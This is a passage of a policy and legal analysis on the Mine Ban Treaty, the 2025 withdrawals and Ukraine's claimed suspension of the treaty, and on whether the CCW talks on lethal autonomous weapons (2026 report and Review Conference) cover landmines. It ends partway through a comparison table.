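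That is good evidence for minefields, but Delval and Rogers acknowledge that they are discussing mines in general. The treaty never prevented the Baltic states from laying anti-vehicle mines, so the military case for leaving depends on how much anti-personnel mines would add. One traditional argument for them is that they stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines.

The ICRC thinks anti-personnel mines would add very little military value. A study it commissioned in 1996 reviewed 26 conflicts and found no evidence that the mines were indispensable. Attackers with the right equipment could get through a minefield fairly quickly unless the defenders were also firing at them. The mines could also hurt the army that laid them. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) describes an 11-kilometre minefield that Australian forces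 laid in Vietnam, where the mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and injured about 250, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

Tollefsen and Evans, who work for the ICRC, believe that drones, sensors and precise artillery have since made anti-personnel mines obsolete. They add that some newer anti-vehicle mines do not need anti-personnel mines to guard them. They cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which offer no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines gave either side a measurable advantage. But they note that such reports rarely distinguish between the two kinds of mine, so the lack of evidence proves little. Drones could even make minefields more useful, because defenders can use them to watch a minefield and attack anyone who stops to clear it.

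Their argument about cost is weaker. They put the price of one American artillery shell filled with anti-personnel mines at about $13,500 in today's money, and compare it with commercial surveillance systems at around $2,000. But a surveillance system cannot stop anyone from crossing a field, and each shell scatters 36 mines, at about $375 a mine.

Some of the objections to leaving came from the armies themselves. Ivanova (2026), in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, recalls that in 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against it. Their commander said that modern weapons were far more efficient and that guarding minefields in peacetime would take a lot of people. Estonian officers also thought their country could defend itself without leaving. The staffing objection is much weaker if soldiers lay the mines only once fighting starts, as the Baltic states plan to do.

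Norway also borders Russia, but decided to stay in the treaty to preserve the stigma against mines. Its choice was easier than Finland's because its border is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the remote Arctic.

Anti-personnel mines probably help a defender who can cover the minefield with fire. Neither side of the debate has shown that they add enough to anti-vehicle mines and drones to justify the danger to the defender's own civilians after the war.

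### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not withdraw under Article 20 because it was already at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on 29 June 2025 to withdraw from the treaty, and his government then looked for a legal way to do it. On 15 July, 299 of the 334 members present in parliament voted for a law to suspend the treaty instead. Three days later, Ukraine notified the UN in a single sentence, which the UN circulated as *Ukraine* (2025).

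Ukraine based its argument on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to withdraw from a treaty or suspend it if there has been a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which its consent was based. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It also cited Russia's extensive use of mines and what it described as Russian leaders' intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

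Two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that Ukraine chose suspension because it intended to resume its obligations once the threat had passed. Ukraine had asked the other members in 2016 and 2018 to address the problem of a non-member attacking a member, and the lawyers say it got no response. They add that Ukrainians find it hard to believe mines are ineffective after watching Russian minefields stop the Ukrainian army.

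The treaty's wording is a serious obstacle to suspending it. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the ban is meant above all for wartime. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, accepts that Ukraine may not have expected a war on this scale, but argues that any state joining the treaty could foresee fighting some kind of war. The two Ukrainian lawyers partly agree. They write that another armed conflict would not be enough to suspend a treaty designed for armed conflicts, and that Ukraine needs something much more fundamental. They leave open whether the failure of the 1994 promises and the alleged genocide would qualify.

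Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also rely on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which excludes the effects of an outbreak of hostilities between states from the convention's rules. If that is right, Ukraine cannot rely on Article 62, but it might still appeal to a similar rule on changed circumstances in customary law. The words "under any circumstances" are a stronger argument against Ukraine because they apply under either set of rules. Article 20 also weakens Ukraine's case, since its wartime limit on withdrawal would mean little if a state at war could suspend the treaty instead.

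The other members rejected the suspension. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) reports that Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland sent objections to the UN. Ukraine did not attend the members' yearly meeting in December 2025, where, Abramson reports, members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already said in July that he was "gravely alarmed" by the steps Ukraine and the other five were taking, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk gravely alarmed by steps to withdraw* (2025).

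The meeting was milder about the five lawful exits, expressing only "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

The other members therefore still regard Ukraine as a member, but they have little means of making it comply. The two Ukrainian lawyers point out that the yearly meeting has no power to rule on violations. Delval and Rogers think another member might be able to bring a legal case, but it would first have to show that each member owes its obligations to all the others. There are growing signs that Ukrainian forces are making and using the mines.

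### Production, purchases and promises

Finland plans to acquire a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, or about €100 each, according to WP Tech's *Graniczą z Rosją. Chcą kupić milion min przeciwpiechotnych* (2026), a Polish news report from October. In 2025, Finland and Lithuania told Reuters that they intended to start making mines at home in 2026. Lithuania also reportedly wants to supply some to Ukraine.

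Poland has discussed making between several hundred thousand and a million mines for the fortifications on its eastern border. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, hopes to produce millions. By September 2026, Polish engineers had developed new types, according to Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy. "Setki latających kulek"* (2026). One jumps into the air and throws fragments in every direction, and another goes off when someone pulls a wire, though both designs are old.

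As of February 2026, Latvia had reported no plans to make or buy mines, even though it had told the UN that nothing else could replace them.

Leaving the treaty did not immediately lead to mined borders. In the week of Poland's exit, Ivanova still hoped that none of the departing states would lay mines. The Baltic states intend to lay them only if fighting breaks out, and Polish officials spoke of using them only against "real threats". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the border within 48 hours of a threat, according to a news digest published beside *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Waiting until there is a threat would spare civilians in peacetime, but soldiers in a hurry may find it harder to mark and record where they put the mines.

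In its notice, Lithuania promised to use fences, warning signs and military monitoring, to record mined areas and to start clearing them without delay once active hostilities end. It also reaffirmed that it would obey Amended Protocol II, which already requires much of this. Poland, Latvia and Finland gave no such detail in their notices. None of the four promised that its mines would destroy themselves or that soldiers could switch them off remotely.

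The United States loosened its landmine policy during the same months. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a new policy that would drop the Biden administration's geographic limits and let senior commanders decide when to use self-destructing anti-personnel mines.

### Should a member be able to leave during a war?

Drafters of a weapons treaty have to decide whether a member under attack may suspend it. One argument for allowing this is fairness, since Ukraine gave up a weapon that its invader had never agreed to give up. Another is that a clause barring states from leaving during a war gives nervous governments a reason to leave in peacetime, and they may never come back. A right to suspend the treaty could keep them in it, and drafters could attach conditions. For example, they might allow suspension only if the enemy was already using the weapon, and still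 require the state to record and fence every minefield.

The argument against letting states suspend the ban in wartime is that a weapons ban matters most during a war. If an invaded state could suspend the treaty, an invader that belonged to it would claim the same right, probably by insisting that it was the one under attack. The 1907 convention on naval mines was so flexible that its rules bound no one in a war if even one participant was not a member. A defending army also lays mines mostly in its own country, and Droege and Brehm argue that a government has good reason to keep the ban even when its enemy ignores it, because doing so helps protect its own people.

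For mines, a firm rule against leaving in wartime seems better than a right to leave, which would probably not have kept the five states in the treaty. An army needs stocks and trained engineers before an attack, and the treaty forbids its members to make or stockpile the mines. Latvia, for example, had destroyed its last mines by 2010. To satisfy these governments, the treaty would have had to let them keep mines ready in peacetime, which would have undone much of its success in reducing the world's stockpiles.

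A longer notice period would make it harder to leave the ban when war seems close. It might also have led the five states to give notice sooner, perhaps in 2022.

The choice of exit rule matters more when an army can acquire the banned weapon quickly. If its drones needed only a software update to attack on their own, the army could have the banned weapon on the day the government suspended the treaty. Frightened governments would then have less reason to leave early, but the ban could disappear within hours of the first attack.

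## Do the talks on autonomous weapons cover mines and other simple triggers?

The expert group's text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Any working mine can engage, or attack, a target, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether it also identifies and selects one. Depending on the answer, a new instrument could regulate all mines, only those with elaborate sensors, or none.

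### From the December draft to the final report

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces how the group arrived at these three verbs. In 2019 the group referred to "identification, selection or engagement", so a weapon that did any one of these things by itself could count. Later drafts generally used "and", which covers fewer weapons because a weapon must do everything on the list. In May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, cut "identify" because he considered it part of selecting. Some states feared that the shorter wording would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from others, and he put the word back in December.

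Delegates had meanwhile considered a definition under which a weapon identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching "a person or object against a pre-determined target profile". That would have made it hard to deny that a mine identifies a target when it compares a sound or a magnetic reading with a stored pattern. The December draft restored the word but left out the definition.

That draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds three clauses to the test. A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets. It also counts if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. The third clause allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but doesn't list any. Mines and fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target after launch, are obvious candidates. At the group's March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the draft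 might cover such missiles.

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 covers a weapon that "is capable of" the three tasks and still leaves the wording open to future understandings. Its main addition is an exception for attacks in which people choose the target. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, it applies when those planning or carrying out the attack decide both the specific target and the timing.

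The Pentagon already had a similar category, semi-autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that these attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

In the last week of talks, delegates argued over whether the exception should refer to a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session, records Bangladesh's delegate saying that a "specific group of targets" might still let a weapon choose individual targets within a broad category, but that a "group of specific targets" would mean a person had determined each one. Panama and Colombia also preferred the latter, while Spain and South Korea were content with the chair's wording.

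In den Bosch kept his wording but read an interpretation into the record before the report was adopted. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the attackers themselves must have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a category or class of targets and it finds the members itself.

For example, according to CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, the US Army designed one version of its ATACMS missile to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, each of which would search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. The exception seems to apply if a crew fires the missile at a column of tanks it has already located, even though each submunition picks its own tank. It does not apply if the crew fires at a forest where there might be tanks. Bangladesh's wording would probably have brought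 both attacks under the rules.

Ireland thought the exception was a loophole in either form. Its delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed referring to the time and circumstances of the attack, and the final report's condition about timing seems to partly address this concern.

The exception does little to keep mines out of the talks. A soldier who lays a mine chooses a place and a kind of victim, such as any vehicle above a certain weight, but not a particular lorry. Under the chair's interpretation, the soldier has chosen only a category. Mines therefore stay outside the text only if they do not identify or select targets, or if states agree to exclude them.

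In den Bosch also put on record that a weapon's status does not depend on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to make status depend on these, but had not adopted them. This avoids the kind of dispute that the words "primarily designed" caused in mine law. A manufacturer could not exempt a drone from the rules by describing its ability to choose targets as a backup. The exception does depend on use, however, so the text could cover a drone on a flight where it chooses its own target but not cover the same drone on a flight where its pilot chooses.

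Some governments may not feel bound by the chair's interpretation, because it is a statement about the report and not part of it. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty also relied on an oral understanding, in their case about anti-handling devices, and four years later technical experts still could not agree on how to apply it.

### Does a mine select anything?

Frank Sauer considers a tripwire mine to be simply on or off, but he thinks an anti-tank mine has a crude autonomy if its sensors can tell one vehicle from another.

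Sari would leave out more. He starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose between alternatives, and from the way armies choose targets. NATO staff begin with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it in stages, checking the intelligence, the law and the commander's priorities, before approving some for attack. Mines and booby traps typically "make no comparative choice, but merely react to environmental stimuli".

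His example of a weapon that does select targets is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area searching for radar signals. It compares any signal it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval.

The contrast is less sharp than Sari suggests. A Harpy that detects only one hostile radar has no targets to choose between and attacks because the signal matches. An anti-tank mine with acoustic and magnetic sensors also compares readings with a stored description and ignores whatever doesn't fit. The Harpy searches for its target while the mine waits, which affects how large an area is in danger but not whether a person approved the strike. Sari's argument is strongest for a tripwire, which responds to anything that pulls it hard enough. He writes "typically", which leaves room for a different answer about more elaborate mines.

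Humanitarian organisations give the broadest answer. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention, and it counts mines among them. When it first explained what it meant by selecting, in 2015, it included searching for or detecting a target, and even a pressure plate detects a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from how the weapons work. Any system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile, and even a simple mine has one. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025), a think-tank article, counts both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among the autonomous weapons already in use.

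The United States avoids the question by excluding mines by name from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive applies to weapons that can "select and engage targets" once someone has activated them. The Pentagon last reissued it in January 2023, and Sari was still citing that version in August 2026. American officials told the expert group in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that their definitions do not depend on how sophisticated a machine's reasoning is, so the exclusion cannot rest on mines being too simple.

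The directive's drafters may have excluded mines just to be cautious, since the same list excludes unguided munitions, which do not select anything. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that they thought mines would otherwise meet their definition. In a 2025 paper for the group, which Sari quotes, the United States gave a more practical reason for excluding mines and booby traps, which is that Amended Protocol II already provides "a sound legal framework" for them. Sari reports that the group has also treated them as covered by that protocol.

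| Test | Tripwire mine | Anti-tank mine with several sensors | Drone that hunts for whatever its classifier labels a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC and Article 36 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sauer | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sari | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Directive 3000.09 | Excluded by name | Excluded by name | Covered |
| Expert group, September 2026 | Probably not covered | Open to dispute | Covered |

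If every mine counted as an autonomous weapon, the new rules would apply to weapons that states have regulated separately since 1980, and many governments would have to review minefields they consider lawful. Russia, India, Pakistan and the other CCW members that have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty would have a strong reason to block such rules.

Leaving out everything that "merely reacts" creates a different problem. The owner of a drone that waits beside a road and attacks without a pilot could argue that it is not a mine, because it flies, and not an autonomous weapon, because it only responds to a stimulus. If both arguments succeeded, only the general law of war would apply to the drone.

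### Limits on time, place and targets

The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It then lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control:

- restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself
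- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or both
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects"

Under these rules, a commander might allow a drone to attack no more than two armoured vehicles, within an area five kilometres wide, for half an hour. The limit on engagements matters most for weapons that can fire repeatedly, such as sentry guns. A mine can explode only once, so the equivalent would be a limit on how many mines an army lays. The restriction on learning would rarely affect simple weapons, which do not learn in use.

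The December draft gives no figures and would leave the duration to whoever uses the weapon, whereas Amended Protocol II specifies how many scattered anti-personnel mines may still work after 120 days. A commander who chose a year would have set a limit, but would struggle to show that anyone could anticipate the weapon's effects for that long. The wording on deactivation is also loose, because a weapon with a timer but no off switch would satisfy it, even though nobody could stop it from attacking a bus before the timer ran out.

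The draft borrows from the mine ban in one place. States could keep autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in "the minimum quantity necessary". The Mine Ban Treaty has almost the same allowance, and some members have kept thousands of mines under it for years without using them.

The final report is weaker. According to 日本時事新聞, it still calls for appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area, but states need to be able to stop or neutralise a weapon only as far as feasible. China's reading of a similar phrase in Amended Protocol II shows how much discretion such words leave. The restriction to military objects had already been dropped by the summer.

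At a September meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye agreed to the report only after putting several understandings on record. It does not accept that "control" means constant direct control by a person, or that the word "must" in the report creates new obligations for states.

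### The ICRC's two additions

Before the final session, the ICRC asked the group to add two rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly the same wording that defines an anti-personnel mine.

The proposal is wider than the mine definition in two ways. It covers weapons "designed or used" in this manner, so a government could not defend a weapon by citing its designers' intent, as France did with vehicle mines that a person can set off. It also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, which would include a drone that searches from the air for human shapes and can operate without anyone coming near it.

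The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects that armed groups, criminals and police forces would acquire the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary.

The ban would require a person to approve each shot at a human being, even in places such as closed military zones, where a government could argue that there are no civilians and that a sentry gun would protect its soldiers. This requirement would put the defender at a disadvantage, but the gun's sensors could not reliably recognise a surrender even where there were no civilians. The East German border also shows that people inside a closed area are not all lawful targets.

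The proposal would make a waiting drone illegal if a person's presence triggered its attack and no operator intervened, whether or not lawyers called it a mine. If mines count as autonomous weapons, it would also ban anti-personnel mines for every state that accepted it, including any of the holdouts. The ICRC does not argue for this in its paper, but it follows from the proposal and the ICRC's own broad definition. Governments that want to keep their mines would probably insist on an explicit exclusion before accepting the proposal.

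The other addition would restore the lost restriction on targets, in clearer language. It would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of how, where or for what purpose someone uses them, and they can lose that status just as quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to attack that bus could not detect the change.

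This rule suits simple weapons because a classifier can learn to recognise the shape of a tank but not what a bus is currently being used for. It would not remove the risk entirely, since a tank's crew may be surrendering. It would also bar autonomous weapons from attacking many lawful targets, including civilian lorries carrying ammunition, which armies would need an operator to attack.

The group did not adopt the ban on weapons that target people. In a later paper for the Review Conference, the ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles of the law of war without agreeing on the substance of any new prohibitions or restrictions. It also regretted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite broad support.

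### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the group's work. Several proposals had been made by then, and 日本時事新聞 compared them with the outcome.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
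| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A document whose legal status remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting in September that Russia, too, saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

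The seven states that wanted a protocol had much wider support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Jurist explains that this count includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

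Any party in Geneva could block a decision, however many others supported it. A Channel NewsAsia report of 21 November and Jurist both attribute the weaker outcome to opposition from major powers, including the United States and Russia. There were many objections, and the parties could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, but the final document does not name the states that objected.

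They did endorse the elements in the September report, including the description of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25. They also gave the expert group a stronger task. From 2024 to 2026 it had to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and it must now write the instrument itself. They avoided the word "negotiate" in the decision, and asked the group to consider whether states need to codify and develop the law and to recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol.

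Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's disappointment seems better founded. The group agreed to most of the September text by leaving out the rules that would have restricted armies most, and it has no new way to overcome an objection. It spent 30 days of formal meetings on the elements and will have 20 for the instrument itself. However, the United States did not get the five years it had wanted, or a requirement that the document be non-binding.

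The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, then for ten more days in 2028. It must adopt its report by consensus, so one government could prevent it from recommending a protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The CCW has 128 parties, and 111 of them had accepted its ban on blinding laser weapons by May 2026, three decades after the ban was adopted.

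Negotiators could use the same two years to settle the status of mines. An explicit exclusion is the most likely result, because the United States already favours one and the other holdouts have reason to agree. If the exclusion covered any weapon that reacts to a stimulus, a government could use it to remove a waiting drone from both sets of rules. Negotiators could prevent this by excluding only devices that Amended Protocol II already covers.

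## What does mine history show about governing autonomous weapons, and where does it mislead?

The expert group has until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. People who want very different results all cite landmines. Human Rights Watch sees the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent for a ban, while John Lewis, in the Yale Law Journal, preferred the 1996 technical rules on mines. Others think campaigners have copied the mine ban too closely.

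### Did states ban mines because nobody controls them?

In 2018 Docherty told the expert group, on behalf of Human Rights Watch, that states have often banned weapons that no human controls. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that the victim sets off but allows those that an operator fires. An autonomous weapon also strikes without a person controlling when it strikes or whom it hits, so states should ban it for the same reason. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) adds evidence from chemical and biological weapons. A 1969 report by the UN Secretary-General called controllability "a most important consideration" in the use of these weapons, because the wind can carry them anywhere.

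Docherty also cited the 1907 convention on naval mines, but she described its one-hour limit as covering all sea mines, when it covered only unanchored ones.

Anti-vehicle mines are a bigger problem for the argument. Nobody controls when they explode either, yet the states at Oslo left them legal. In 2008, states also exempted some sensor-fuzed weapons from the ban on cluster munitions, although no person chooses which vehicle those weapons hit. A lack of human control was therefore not enough for states to ban a weapon. The Mine Ban Treaty is a better precedent for a narrower rule against weapons that a person's presence sets off.

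Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposals include a rule like this, which would ban weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. They would also ban any weapon that by its nature selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, but mine law gives much less support for this second ban.

Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) says landmines are generally considered "automatic, not autonomous". The organisation can still use landmines as a precedent, since two kinds of weapon can share a fault, but it cannot also claim that states have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon.

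Lewis objects that there is "no such thing as a fully autonomous weapon", because a commander always decides to deploy the weapon and sets its mission and area. But a soldier who buries a mine makes the same decisions, and under the Mine Ban Treaty they do not count as sufficient control.

### Would the major powers accept rules instead?

Lewis assumes that the law of war exists to reduce suffering, so he sets aside the objection that letting a machine kill is wrong in itself. He argues that some uses of autonomous weapons, such as operating a robotic submarine far from civilians, would endanger hardly anyone. The rules could depend on the quality of the weapon's sensors, the number of civilians nearby, whether the enemy wears uniforms and whether a supervisor can cancel an attack. A drone with a poor camera might be lawful on a remote battlefield but not in a city.

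He gives two reasons why autonomous weapons are better suited to regulation than mines were. Armies will probably be able to track autonomous weapons and switch them off remotely, so the weapons should not keep killing people for years. They may also become able to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Remote shutdown needs a working radio link. Horowitz and Macdonald list the loss of communications among the situations in which armies would find autonomy most useful. An army that buys autonomous drones because the enemy jams its radios cannot count on recalling them. It could fit the drones with timers, but that is the same kind of safeguard used in self-deactivating mines.

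Lewis argues on political grounds that partial compliance with modest rules does more good than a ban that influential states refuse to sign. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine has already weakened the claim about compliance. The November 2026 Review Conference tested whether the major powers would agree to negotiate rules at all.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of that conference. By about two in the morning, treaty supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result. The text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone from the text by half past three.

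So Russia rejected something much weaker than a ban, which counts against Lewis's argument. Russia may still accept limits later. When it accepted the 1996 rules on mines, many governments already wanted a total ban, and that pressure may have made the technical rules easier to accept. Lewis acknowledges some evidence that a ban can strengthen more modest rules.

States can combine prohibitions with restrictions. Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that many arms treaties, including Amended Protocol II, prohibit some things and restrict others. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that treating anything short of a ban as failure can hide points on which governments already agree.

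### Can campaigners repeat the mine ban?

Horowitz and Macdonald attribute the success of the mine campaign to strong coordination, publicity, arguments based on accepted law, and UN meetings where campaigners could reach governments. By 1996 the campaign included about 600 organisations in more than 40 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 64 organisations in 28 countries by 2017 and shared some of the mine campaign's leaders.

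They still expected a ban on autonomous weapons to be much harder to achieve, because governments disagreed about how to define them, there were no known casualties, and armies might find the weapons very useful.

Their point about casualties is out of date. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that autonomous weapons are already in use in some wars. Their point about the UN also needs qualifying. UN meetings gave campaigners access to diplomats, but governments agreed to the mine ban only after its supporters had moved negotiations outside the CCW.

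In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns on mines and autonomous weapons with the one that led to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which sounds like science fiction |
| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Failure to distinguish civilians | Lack of human control, not yet a clear legal rule |
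| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Clear type of weapon? | Yes | Yes | No, since many weapons can have autonomous functions |
| Campaign | Mostly quiet persuasion by the ICRC | Over a thousand organisations | 160 organisations |
| Government support | Led by Sweden and France, later the United States | Led by Canada | 30 states, with no clear leader |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, then separate talks | CCW |

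The laser ban did not need a mass movement. The ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991 and used their findings to persuade governments. The United States first opposed a ban and later became one of its main supporters.

Rosert and Sauer think the campaign against autonomous weapons was wrong to emphasise an argument borrowed from the mine campaign, that the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. This might stop being true as the technology improves. They recommend arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. They also want states to adopt a general duty to keep weapons under human control, because it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover.

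The best objection to the dignity argument comes from Sauer, who supports it. He had argued against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but noted in 2024 that armies already accept this with anti-tank mines, even though tanks have people inside. Anyone who relies on dignity has to either oppose anti-tank mines too or explain why a tank's crew deserves less protection than a soldier on foot.

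Their worry about defining the weapon is easier to answer because, as Bruun notes, states have based prohibitions on how a weapon functions, what it does to people and how an army uses it, as well as on its physical design. The table's "yes" for mines is also too simple, since adding a tripwire can turn a legal Claymore into a banned mine.

Rosert and Sauer also wanted the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they say the convention allows. That looks unlikely after a conference that could not even adopt rules of procedure. The alternative is to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions each gave up on the CCW after one failed attempt. When the article appeared, campaigners against autonomous weapons had stayed through two review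 conferences, and they have now stayed through a third.

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to move the negotiations elsewhere. They cited research suggesting that a new rule needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones, before it spreads quickly. The campaign's latest count is 98 states, well above a third, although some are only open to negotiations. Seven governments now lead the effort together. The United States and Russia are still not among the supporters, so a treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably leave out some of the armies most likely to use the weapons, as the mine ban did.

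### Is it better to act early?

In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn argues that states should set limits before armies depend on a weapon. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers before anyone used them widely, but they started regulating mines after armies had stocked millions. Clearing mines has taken decades, and several European states decided to leave the mine ban when they felt threatened. An advocacy paper by the ICRC (2026) also uses blinding lasers to argue that "taking action early pays off".

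Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, gives a good reply in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up. Soldiers could still dazzle an enemy temporarily and use lasers for aiming, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one condition, an active public campaign. Crootof thought they had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which past bans failed to stop.

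Bruun makes a similar point about the CCW, whose outright bans mostly cover weapons that armies did not want. If so, the laser ban may have succeeded because demand was low, not because states acted early. The 1907 naval mine convention came soon after the mines were first used on a large scale, but it failed to restrain their use.

Crootof's conditions are not a reliable test either. One is that armies have not yet adopted the weapon, but anti-personnel mines were standard equipment in 1997 and most governments banned them anyway.

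It is also too late to act early on some autonomous weapons. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) lists several that were already in service, including Chinese and Russian sea mines that select a target and determine when to launch a torpedo at it. Nunn's proposal avoids part of this problem because it would ban only weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and would strictly regulate other autonomous functions. An army could then keep its automatic missile defences, but the ban would cover drones that hunt infantry without such control, which would have obvious uses in a war like the one in Ukraine.

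Another disadvantage of acting before a weapon spreads is that campaigners have fewer of the photographs and hospital records that helped the mine campaign. The campaign against blinding lasers managed without such evidence partly because anyone can imagine going blind.

### How similar are the weapons?

The next table compares anti-personnel mines with simple autonomous weapons, such as a drone with a narrow image classifier, and with weapons that use more sophisticated AI.

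| Feature | Anti-personnel mine | Simple autonomous weapon | Sophisticated AI weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
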